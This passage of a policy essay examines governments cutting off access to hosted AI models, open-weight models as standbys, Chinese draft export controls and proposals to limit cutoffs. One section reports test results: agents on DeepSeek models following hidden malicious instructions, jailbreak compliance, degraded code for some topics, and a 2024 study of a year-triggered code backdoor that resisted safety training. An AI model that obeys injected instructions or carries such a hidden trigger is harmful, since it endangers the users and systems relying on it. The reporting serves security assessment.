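Only the court's decision was clearly a response to a cutoff, which had targeted the court itself. Microsoft made its commitment after the United States had sanctioned the prosecutor but about two weeks before the press reported the loss of his email, so fear of sanctions may have prompted it. Nolan reports that Germany, France and the Netherlands had removed Microsoft from public-sector infrastructure before June 2026, but gives no figures. The European Parliament replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant because of concerns about the collection of personal data, not a cutoff.

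Market figures don't show customers leaving foreign providers in large numbers either. European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, and the Commission wrote in June 2026 that it had stagnated since. If customers had moved 2 percent of their spending with foreign providers to European ones, the share would have risen to 16.7 percent. Market share doesn't reflect low-cost preparations, such as a gateway or a tested second model, and the figure is too early to reflect the order against Anthropic. Nobody appears to have published a count of cloud or AI contracts by the supplier's nationality that covers the months before and after either event.

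So far the cutoffs seem to have changed what European politicians say more than what European customers buy. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks the fear is overblown because Washington could coerce its allies without ordering its most profitable companies to shut off their services. That is a fair argument about deliberate coercion of Europe, but the June order was aimed at an American company and cut off Europeans anyway, so customers also need protection from unintended cutoffs.

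Direct targets of a cutoff have had to replace what they lost, while for others preparation is still optional. Huawei built an operating system after it lost access to Google's services, and Russia spent hundreds of billions of roubles on software.

### China and the Nvidia chips

China has taken precautions against a cutoff that may not be technically possible. In April 2025 the US government blocked Nvidia from selling Chinese companies the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. In July it agreed to allow the sales again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, including technology for tracking its location and shutting it down remotely.

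Nvidia denied that its chips contain any "backdoor" that would let someone control them remotely. A few days later, its security chief added that they have no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit one. Nobody has published evidence of a remote shut-off in the H20. The suspicion had some basis in American politics, since members of Congress had proposed in May to require advanced chips to reveal their location. This requirement would make smuggling easier to detect, but it would not let anyone switch off a chip.

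The Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia's sales of the chip fell from 4.6 billion dollars in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about 50 million dollars in the quarter that ended in October, by which time American licences were available again. Nvidia's finance chief blamed geopolitics and growing competition within China.

Fear of a hidden switch is only one possible reason for the fall. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, and a security warning is a convenient way to encourage that. Washington had also just shown that it could stop the supply of new chips with a letter, which gave those companies reason enough to look for another supplier. According to Reiners, American officials relaxed the controls on Nvidia's chips later in 2025 because restricting China's access would only give more of the market to Huawei.

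### What small states can and cannot build

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries without a frontier developer combine several modest protections. These countries would negotiate guarantees of access with the governments of countries that have one, keep open-weight models as a fallback, share computing resources with their neighbours, train specialists and maintain basic computer security. The proposal centres on control over inference, the running of an already trained model. Woodward and Rogoyski also give rough costs for what such a state can afford.

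| What the state gets | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Legal control over data, and power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal work |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under 10 million dollars per model |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

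A small state cannot train frontier models and keep pace with the leaders. The cost of the final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. If the growth continues, a state that matched the leaders' spending this year and then kept its budget constant would spend 29 percent as much as they do next year and 8 percent the year after. It would also need the computers. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, while Britain's flagship AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, uses about 5 megawatts.

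A state that loses access can partly catch up over time, because better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. A determined state can therefore always build a model as capable as last year's. Woodward and Rogoyski think such a model would handle much routine cyber defence, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, but would not be enough against attackers with the newest systems.

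Richer countries remain dependent too. The EU plans four or five gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each, fewer in total than the 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single American site, and it has to import the chips. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put 148 billion dollars into AI since early 2024, but it relies on American chips and had to accept American limits on its cooperation with China. About 70 percent of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. The think tank concluded that building national data centres to escape American clouds mostly moves the dependence to another layer of American technology.

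A country that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones. Depending on suppliers for hardware rather than for the AI service itself therefore gives a government time to negotiate, even if it never becomes independent.

Small companies cannot take most of these measures. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that millions of small and medium-sized businesses will bear the consequences with little control over them. Such a business can still keep its data and test cases on its own systems, hold an account with a second provider, and ask its software suppliers whether they have done the same.

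## Can downloadable models replace a service that may be withdrawn?

Whoever runs a hosted service can switch it off, so changing providers only changes who controls access. An open-weight model on the customer's own disk avoids this problem. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 26 July 2026, the largest release of its kind until then, according to LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out*. The weights take up about 1.4 terabytes and download in a little over three hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Anyone who downloaded them still has the model, whatever Moonshot or the Chinese or US government has decided since.

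### What a copy protects and what it leaves exposed

A downloaded copy also keeps working if the model's developer goes bankrupt. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that frontier laboratories borrow far ahead of their earnings and depend on investors' confidence, so a hosted model could disappear for purely commercial reasons.

Moonshot can still withhold the next version. It published Kimi K3.1 Pro about a hundred days after K3. If it had kept the newer model to itself, people who had downloaded K3 could have kept using it, but it would have started to become outdated. They also have no right to support. If K3 gives strange answers in a hospital, the hospital has to find out why itself or pay a specialist firm that knows the model.

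The computers needed to run a downloaded model are more exposed to a cutoff than the model file. A hospital that runs K3 on its own servers can continue until they wear out, though it may then have trouble buying new ones. One that rents servers from an American cloud company still depends on a service that can be withdrawn. If sanctions name the hospital, the company closes the account, and the hospital loses any copy of the weights stored only there.

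Downloadable models come with different licences. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released its V4-Pro model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work. K3 has its own licence, which *Kimi K3 Research Notes*, an inventory of the release, describes as more restrictive than the terms for Moonshot's accompanying code. A developer can also choose stricter terms for its next model, so a company that builds a product on one version cannot count on the same terms for the next.

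Open weights help even customers who never run a model themselves. Several companies can host the same published model, so a customer who loses one host can move to another without changing models. In the imaginary case of the Belgian hospital, switching took seven weeks mainly because the new model behaved differently from the old one. Moving the same model to another host would require a few days of technical checks, provided that the new host runs it with the same settings.

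### What a standby costs

The memory a model needs is the number of its weights times the space each one takes. Moonshot publishes K3's 2.8 trillion weights in a compressed form that uses four bits, or half a byte, for each:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

K3 uses less than 4 percent of its weights at a time, which keeps the amount of calculation modest. For each word or fragment of a word, it picks 16 of 896 "experts", or groups of weights, so that about 104 billion weights are active, according to the model's official description, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. But the next word may need different experts, so all the weights have to stay in the chips' memory.

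Companies that rent out chips disagree about the smallest machine that can run Kimi K3. Thunder Compute writes that no single server has enough memory. Vast.ai writes in *Kimi K3* that one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips is enough, and the model's page lists a Dell server with those chips as compatible. The arithmetic supports Vast.ai, because eight B300s with 288 gigabytes each have 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and leave about 0.9 terabytes for the texts it is working on. Thunder Compute also reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving many users, because the model's experts sit on different chips and have to exchange data constantly. A triage program for 150 patients a day would need one server, while a ministry with thousands of staff might need the larger cluster.

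The table uses round, illustrative prices. An eight-chip server costs 500,000 euros and lasts four years. It draws 15 kilowatts, and cooling adds 30 percent. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for both comes to about 34,000 euros a year. An engineer costs 100,000 euros a year, and renting a chip costs 5 euros an hour. The small model has 30 billion weights, which take up 15 gigabytes and fit on a single graphics card in a workstation costing 10,000 euros.

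| Standby | Machines | Electricity or rent | Staff | Total per year (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model on one workstation | 2,500 | 1,600 | 10,000 | 14,100 |
| K3 on disk, with eight chips rented for two weeks of rehearsal | 500 | 13,400 | 50,000 | 63,900 |
| K3 on two of the customer's own servers | 250,000 | 68,000 | 200,000 | 518,000 |
| K3 on 64 of the customer's own chips | 1,000,000 | 272,000 | 400,000 | 1,672,000 |

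For the parcel company in the earlier example, a standby that worked within three days would save 5.4 million euros in a cutoff. Buying two servers for it would be worthwhile only if the yearly risk of a cutoff was above 9.6 percent. Keeping a model on disk and renting chips during a cutoff would be worthwhile above 1.2 percent, so even the company that put its risk at 2 percent and refused a standby at 250,000 euros should do this. Renting the chips for a 30-day cutoff would cost another 28,800 euros, far less than the loss prevented.

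The cheap version works only if the company can rent chips when it needs them. It would have to choose a cloud that the same order doesn't reach, and if an order cut off thousands of customers at once, they would all be looking for chips in the same week. A hospital that can't wait three days should keep at least a small model running on a machine in the building. Even if such a model recovered only half of the parcel company's loss, it would pay for itself if the risk of losing access were above about 0.5 percent.

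Buyers most easily forget the cost of staff. Somebody has to update the software that runs the model, repeat the tests after each change and be on call when it fails. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a warning in Moonshot's release notes that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. Moonshot advises setting explicit limits, which a hospital would need to write and test before an emergency.

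For ordinary office work, K3 was a respectable substitute for Fable 5, the Anthropic model that users lost in June. On GDPval-AA, which ranks models by comparing their work on professional tasks in pairs, K3 scored 1,686 and Fable 5 scored 1,747. By the usual formula for such ratings, a judge would prefer Fable 5's work about 59 percent of the time. K3 also scored higher than Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic's customers fell back on. Open models lag further behind in hacking, according to British and American tests of K3.

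### Who runs them, and why

Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads on the hosting site Hugging Face by January 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people depend on the models, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, while a company that keeps one copy for years counts once. A better measure of use is the share held by Chinese open models among the top models on OpenRouter, about 61 percent, but most of that traffic goes to hosts that can close an account. Nobody appears to have counted the organisations that keep a copy on their own machines as a precaution against a cutoff.

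Public institutions have adopted open weights mostly for reasons other than the risk of losing a service. AI Singapore, a state-funded research programme, needed a model that handled Southeast Asian languages well. It built its earlier versions on American models and released one built on Qwen in November 2025. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi also built a reasoning model on Qwen. In China, around 300 hospitals had installed DeepSeek's models by the spring of 2025, partly because the models were cheap and could run inside the hospitals, keeping patients' records under their control. Doctors writing in the medical journal *JAMA* asked whether this was "too fast, too soon", since few of the hospitals had tested the models thoroughly.

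The June order gave customers a new reason to switch. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order, told the court that losing Fable was eroding its viability as a business. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) expects every unpredictable interruption to push developers, companies and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. Reiners thinks Europeans may find Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi irresistible, although their governments have grown to distrust Chinese technology over the years. Neither writer gives figures for customers who moved because of the order.

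### What testers found in Chinese models

Objections to Chinese AI are often about the hosted versions. Early in 2025 Italy blocked DeepSeek's app, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices, chiefly because it sends users' data to China. If a hospital runs a downloaded copy on its own servers and controls the network connection, no data goes to China. But the copy still contains whatever the developer trained into the weights.

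In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of DeepSeek's models. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were twelve times more likely than agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they had to read. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek model also repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party about four times as often as the American models did. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in American sales, but its methods were ordinary and others have found similar weaknesses.

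In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike tested a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's R1. The model wrote code with security flaws in 19 percent of cases, and in 27 percent when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet, although the location had no bearing on the task. R1 also refused about 45 percent of the requests for code that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Training the model to avoid certain subjects may have made it behave worse whenever they come up, and CrowdStrike did not conclude that anybody had planned this.

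These results concern models from 2025 and may not apply to K3 or GLM-5.3, but they suggest that the risk depends heavily on the use. A triage program that reads nurses' notes and returns one of five urgency levels will rarely need to discuss Tibet, and a hidden instruction can at worst make it return the wrong level. A model that obeys instructions hidden in the text it reads is far more dangerous in an agent that reads incoming email and can move money.

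Owners of a copy can also change it. Early in 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions censored in China, which a customer of the hosted version could not have done. A planted flaw would be harder to remove. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024, and ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. Nobody has published evidence of such a trigger in a Chinese model, but outside tests would probably miss one, so a power grid operator has reason to be stricter about a model's origin than an office that uses one to summarise meetings.

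### Beijing's draft controls

The Chinese government can also restrict what its companies release. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal does not cover foreigners' use of a model through an API, a website or an app. It also excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The ministries promised simplified licensing for open-source exports and took comments until 15 November.

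One target of the draft is the sale of Chinese AI companies to foreigners. Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, sees the draft as an attempt to settle such cases in advance by listing the technologies that cannot be transferred abroad without permission.

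A downloaded copy is therefore safe from the draft, but the next release may not be. Rong explains that the restrictions apply to a large model's core technology if it meets any one of these tests:

- Training it took at least 10²⁶ calculations, which is also the threshold in a short-lived American rule of January 2025 on closed models' weights.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

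K3 meets the second test, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, meets the third. Rong expects neither to be affected in practice, because their weights are already public. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model from Baidu, gets no such exemption. The maker of a future model would apparently need a licence before publishing it, because its weights wouldn't yet be public.

How much that matters depends on whether officials can refuse the licence. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account linked to Chinese state television described the licence as automatic for open-source releases, which would make it a formality. But if officials have to review each model, even quickly, they can refuse one. Companies must register certain exports while the rules are pending, and the same account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had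 completed registration for open release and overseas licensing.

Some models would face stricter rules whatever their size. The draft bans the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restricts those trained on "important data", as ChinaTechNews reported. It would also prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, is very good at both tasks. Beijing's treatment of its successor may be the first sign of whether these clauses apply to general-purpose models or only to specialised hacking tools.

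Beijing has reasons both to allow open models and to restrict them. Open releases have won Chinese companies customers abroad, and Xi Jinping said in July that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cautions against reading too much into that remark, because the same speech called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster also notes that people have predicted a crackdown since January 2025 and the releases have continued. Yet Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski pass on a warning that Beijing might change its policy if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

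China seems unlikely to stop releasing open models entirely while they bring in business. More plausibly, it will hold back its strongest hacking models or release them later. Hospitals could cope with that, but cyber defenders who rely on a Chinese model to keep up with attackers could not.

### Washington's side

Trivium China, a research consultancy, says Beijing is limiting the spread of the same models abroad that Washington is limiting in the United States. The US Treasury's investigation in July followed speculation that Moonshot had trained K3 on American models' answers, according to the Atlantic Council. On 21 October China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

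If Washington put Moonshot on its sanctions list, a Belgian hospital's copy of K3 would keep working, but getting another copy could become harder. Hugging Face, an American company, would have to decide whether it could still legally offer Moonshot's files, with little to gain from doing so and a large penalty if it was wrong. American cloud providers that host K3 would face the same decision. A lawyer could argue that freely published weights are "informational materials", which US sanctions law exempts, but the hospital would be safer having already downloaded the file than relying on that argument. It should also keep the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, so that it can recognise a tampered copy.

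Sanctions would cause more trouble for anyone who pays Moonshot for support or a commercial licence, or who sells to American customers. Most of the pressure on companies that sell to Americans would come from their customers. A European arms maker's American partners, for example, might refuse any product with a Chinese model inside, whether or not the law requires it.

Attempts to contain software that people can copy have a poor record. During the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and limited its sale abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source programs, and that the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. The comparison works less well for the largest models, because an encryption program ran on any home computer, while K3 needs a server with chips that the United States can still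 refuse to sell.

### American and European models

A hospital worried about Chinese models can download an American or European one. The developer's nationality matters much less than with a hosted service, because an American order could stop later versions of an American model but can't stop a copy that is already in Ghent. The 2025 US rule that first put weights under export control applied only to closed models, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

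Downloadable models from outside China are less capable than the best Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, is about three months behind. The French company Mistral published Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. Its 675 billion weights take up about 340 gigabytes at half a byte each, a quarter of the memory K3 needs. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus in September 2025 with its training data and methods as well as its weights, so outsiders can check what went into it. No leading Chinese or American developer allows this. The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion weights and was never close to the most capable models.

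For many safety-critical users, the difference in capability won't matter. A triage program needs a model that sorts patients correctly, and a year-old model that has passed the hospital's tests is a better standby than a stronger one that the hospital hasn't tried. Cyber defence is the main exception, because attackers will use the newest model they can get.

American and European companies may stop publishing good models. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that Meta and other American companies pioneered open weights and that Chinese companies now lead. Companies publish models that cost hundreds of millions to train largely to win customers from a leading competitor, so an American company that caught up could lose its reason to publish. Public funding, as in Switzerland, is steadier but has so far paid only for much smaller models.

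### A model that nobody can recall

No one can withdraw a downloaded model from the hospital, but no one can withdraw it from a criminal either. When the US government feared in June that Fable could help hackers, it was able to get the model switched off within hours. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have done little more than stop new downloads from Anthropic's site. A maker also can't repair a published model's safeguards, because users don't have to install the repair and criminals would have good reason not to. Webster objects that anyone with enough computing power can use open weights as they like, including for cyberattacks.

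A large model's size does little to limit misuse, because criminals who don't own a half-million-euro server can rent one. At 5 euros an hour per chip, eight chips cost 40 euros an hour, which is no obstacle to a gang that expects a ransom in the millions. The company renting out the chips could close the account, but it usually doesn't see what its customers run.

Defenders of open weights also argue that recalling one model achieves little while other models can do the same things. That was a good argument in June, when Anthropic found that much weaker models could reproduce the disputed results. The argument weakens as the published model gets closer to the frontier. The first open release of a dangerous ability makes every later recall of a model with that ability pointless, so somebody has to judge that release on its own effects.

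Developers can delay publishing a model's weights to allow time for testing. The British and American testers reported on K3's hacking skills three days before Moonshot published the weights, and Z.ai also held GLM-5.3 back for a time. Such a delay is useful only if somebody has the power to stop the release when the tests turn out badly. The Chinese draft might give Beijing that power over Chinese models, but no American law gives Washington an equivalent power.

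Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Researchers at the AI laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute showed in 2025 that a model trained without texts on biological weapons still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining meant to teach it the subject. It could still use such information when a user supplied it in the prompt. The method suits biology, where the dangerous texts are a small and fairly distinct part of the training data. It would work badly for hacking, because repairing code takes much of the same knowledge as breaking it.

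Some of the conflict goes away if a hospital's backup model doesn't have to be the strongest one. Governments could keep the most dangerous models available only as hosted services, or delay the release of their weights by a year, and still leave hospitals, utilities and small firms with a good backup. A developer can also install a private copy for a customer it trusts. The Pentagon had Claude on its own networks, and Anthropic could not switch it off there. A utility with such a copy would be safe from a sudden cutoff without the weights becoming public, although each extra copy is another that could be stolen.

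## Can a promise of continued access be believed?

A hospital that can't run its own model, or that needs a stronger one than it can download, depends on assurances that a hosted service will stay available. The provider can promise to fight a government order but not to disobey one, so the assurance that matters has to come from the provider's government, which for most of the strongest models is the American one. Chavez describes the American position as "permanent power, temporary restraint". The sanctions and export-control laws that let Washington order a cutoff last until Congress changes them, but its promises to use them sparingly mostly rest on an executive order, a government programme or an official's remark, which any administration can withdraw at short notice.

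A new president can quickly revoke an executive order. Under one that President Biden signed in 2023, the leading AI developers had to tell federal officials how their models had done in safety tests. It lasted until January 2025, when President Trump cancelled it on the day he returned to the White House. In June 2026 he set up a voluntary version of the same reviews.

### Control over access since June

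Trump signed that version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The law firm Spencer Fane explains that the order set up a voluntary 30-day window in which the government can examine a powerful model before release. The order also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but only by stating that nothing "in this section" authorises one. That left the export-control laws as they were, so the department could demand a licence for Fable without contradicting the order's wording.

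OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next model affected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the restricted launch of 26 June as "bad news", according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington. Axios reported on 8 July, twelve days after the launch, that the administration had cleared the model for general release.

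Later in July CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies got early access to new models. Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the recipients themselves, through Project Glasswing and Daybreak respectively. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' repost of the story.

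The White House went over the finished framework for these reviews with selected companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from leaks. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Models with published weights are exempt. During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Nobody outside the process could tell which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether a foreign government could be one.

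Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that even the companies involved were "essentially relying on memory" of the framework's text. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed among the unknowns whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

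The administration has since added public commitments. On 29 September six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. A task force with 120 days to make recommendations started work in October. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December its chairs and the companies agreed to deadlines for four goals of the accord, which is still nonbinding. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

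These published commitments all bind the companies. None of them limits what the government may do to a customer's access.

### Is the review voluntary?

Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's article, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". He argues that the secret standards, the government's say over early access and the threat of another letter like Anthropic's together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The White House points to the order's text and to the companies' freedom not to take part.

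Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. A developer can legally refuse a review, but it knows that the Commerce Department can send an "is informed" letter the same afternoon. OpenAI's acceptance of a limited launch doesn't prove that it was afraid, since a company that sells to the government has other reasons to oblige it. But no developer appears to have openly refused such a request since June, which makes it hard to tell whether the requests are voluntary in practice.

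Customers lose less from a staged release than from a cutoff, because no one has built a service such as a triage program on a model that isn't out yet. Pre-release reviews might even make cutoffs rarer if officials found their objections before anyone depended on a model. The June case gives little reason to expect this, since government testers had examined Fable before its launch and the department still forced it off the market three days after launch.

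### What allies asked for and what they got

| Who | What they wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | American chips | A promise that officials called "ironclad", as long as the country keeps to security terms |
| European Union | Guaranteed access to advanced chips and AI models | Nothing |
| Some G7 members | A channel for "trusted partners" to get the strongest models | Talks |
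| Britain's AI Security Institute | New models to test before release | Access, lost in late September and restored by 11 October |

The promise to the Emirates came from an agreement on AI between the two governments that provides for security standards, audits and joint oversight. Officials used the word "ironclad" after the first meeting of its working group in the spring of 2026. Chavez points out that the promise is neither a law nor a general pledge against cutoffs. It is also easier to keep than a promise about hosted models would be. If Washington broke it, the Emirates would stop receiving new chips, but the data centres they had built would keep running.

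The EU asked for guaranteed access when it had something to offer. In late June it joined Pax Silica, the American initiative to build an AI supply chain that doesn't depend on China. Reiners reports that France had dropped its objections after informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior official for digital policy, went to Washington to sign, and his first request was guaranteed access to American chips and models. The American side did not guarantee this, even informally. Reiners thinks Washington wants allies to be loyal to American technology while it keeps the right to use their dependence. This is an inference, but it fits with Washington giving way on the membership terms and not on access.

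Reiners adds that controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 talks. This is true of early access to unreleased models but less true of models on general sale, because the department lifted its order on Fable at the end of June.

Britain's experience is the best test of access that rests on goodwill. In late September the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others to stop giving new models to the British institute before release. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, its reason was that the developers are American and the United States should test their models first. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October report in the *Telegraph* that the administration had reversed itself. Britain, one of the closest allies of the United States,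 lost and regained its access within about two weeks, both times through an informal request that no court could review.

### The GPS precedent

The US government has once permanently given up a power of this kind. Until May 2000, the US military deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal so that positions could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this practice, called Selective Availability, but the satellites still had the feature, and a later president could have switched it back on. In 2007 the government committed to building future satellites without it, and the first of these reached orbit in December 2018.

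In 2000 the United States promised to stop degrading civilian GPS signals, and its 2007 decision to buy satellites without the feature that degraded them took away the means of breaking that promise. Restoring the feature now would require building and launching new satellites. The closest equivalent to the 2007 decision in AI is a copy of a model on the customer's own machines, like the one Anthropic could not reach on the Pentagon's networks. A treaty or a presidential pledge about hosted models would be only a promise, like the 2000 decision, because the provider could still disable the account.

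The power to blur GPS was also easier to give up. The satellites broadcast one civilian signal to everybody, so blurring it to hurt one country also hurt American pilots and drivers. The American military had its own signal and could still deny GPS in a particular region. An AI provider knows which account each request comes from and can refuse a single customer with almost no effect on the others. Promising continued access to AI would mean giving up a more useful power, so the government has less reason to do it.

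### Proposals for limiting cutoffs

Chavez accepts that Washington will never entirely give up the power to cut off access, and proposes rules limiting its use against allies and trusted partners that keep their own security commitments. The government could cut off a partner only on specific grounds, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, stealing model weights or a serious security breach. Ordinarily it would first give notice and a chance to fix the problem. It would also have to name the law it was using, so that nobody could present the cutoff as a company's own decision.

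Under Chavez's proposal, a complete cutoff would come only after milder steps such as slowing the service or handing it over under supervision, and even then AI systems behind essential public services such as health care would keep running. If the government restricted a whole model rather than a particular customer, it would have to justify the breadth of the restriction and choose the narrowest form that works. Chavez would write these terms first into deals under the American AI Exports Program, which gives selected exports diplomatic and financial support, and later into law.

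Rasser starts from the model and its flaws. Congress would create an independent agency that reviews frontier models for 30 days before release. For an acute threat, the agency could run a 72-hour emergency review and then impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless written findings followed within 30 days. The remedy would depend on the danger:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer repairs the flaw and monitors use.
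- For a moderate increase in what misusers can do, it restricts access and keeps fuller logs.
- For a highly dangerous ability behind safeguards that users can bypass, the agency imposes temporary restrictions until the developer fixes them.
- For an acute threat to national security, the agency issues an emergency order.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each use, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. These limits would apply whatever law an administration relied on, which would close the gap in the June order's disclaimer.

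| Proposal | Would it have changed the June order? | Would it have helped the International Criminal Court? |
|---|---|---|
| Chavez | Probably. A ban on every foreigner would be hard to defend as the narrowest form | Perhaps. Its rulings are not on the list of grounds, but a court may not count as a partner |
| Rasser | Yes, if the agency had rated the bypass as narrow | No |
| Center for American Progress | Anthropic could have gone to court under clear rules, though perhaps too late to matter | No |

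The benefit of Rasser's proposal in June would have come from the 72 hours before the cutoff, when testers could have tried Amazon's technique on other models and found that it added little. The deadlines alone would not have shortened the cutoff, which lasted 18 days, because the agency would have had 30 days for its findings. At its present size, the agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would struggle to do such testing often. Rasser says it has about 30 staff and about $30 million in total funding since 2024, and cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would need $84 million a year.

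Neither Rasser nor the Center for American Progress deals with sanctions on a customer, which caused most of the known cutoffs of single institutions. An agency that certified a model as safe would not have helped the court's prosecutor. Chavez's rules cover sanctions, but the last ground they list, "similar damaging actions", can be interpreted broadly, and an administration in a hurry would be tempted to call most cases emergencies.

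Christakis favours an agreement among democracies, which could restrain other governments as well as the United States. Nayara Energy lost its email because of EU sanctions, and no American law would have prevented that. But the United States would have to sign the agreement, and only about five months ago it refused the EU a much smaller assurance. A government can also usually leave an agreement more easily than it can repeal a statute.

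Even an imperfect law could benefit allies. Under Rasser's plan, they and the United States would first recognise each other's security reviews, then agree on common tests, and only much later align their export controls. Chavez suggests that binding American rules could let the European Commission approve American providers for the stricter levels of its planned cloud law. But the draft's test is whether a country *can* force its providers to disrupt a service, and a promise to do so only rarely would not obviously meet it.

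### The case for a free hand

Some officials prefer not to have fixed rules. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the task force, told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the worst approach would be to write regulation as if knowledge about AI were static. Models do change faster than Congress legislates. A threshold that covered only the most dangerous models in 2024 would now cover ordinary ones too.

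A better argument against such promises is that a provider may need to cut off access quickly. If a customer is copying a model's abilities through thousands of false accounts, thirty days' notice gives it thirty more days to copy. If a new way around a model's safeguards lets anyone break into hospital computer systems, a 72-hour review leaves it open for three days. A list of protected services would also tempt attackers to work through a protected account.

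These are good reasons for an emergency procedure, which both Chavez and Rasser include, but they don't justify cutting off a court or a clinic without explanation. Kupor's objection applies to technical thresholds, but a duty to give reasons, warn the customer and answer to a judge does not go out of date when a better model appears.

Few critics deny that the government needs a power of this kind. The Center for American Progress says that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos too. Dario Amodei, whose company was subject to the June order, wrote that month that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. According to Rozenshtein, Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

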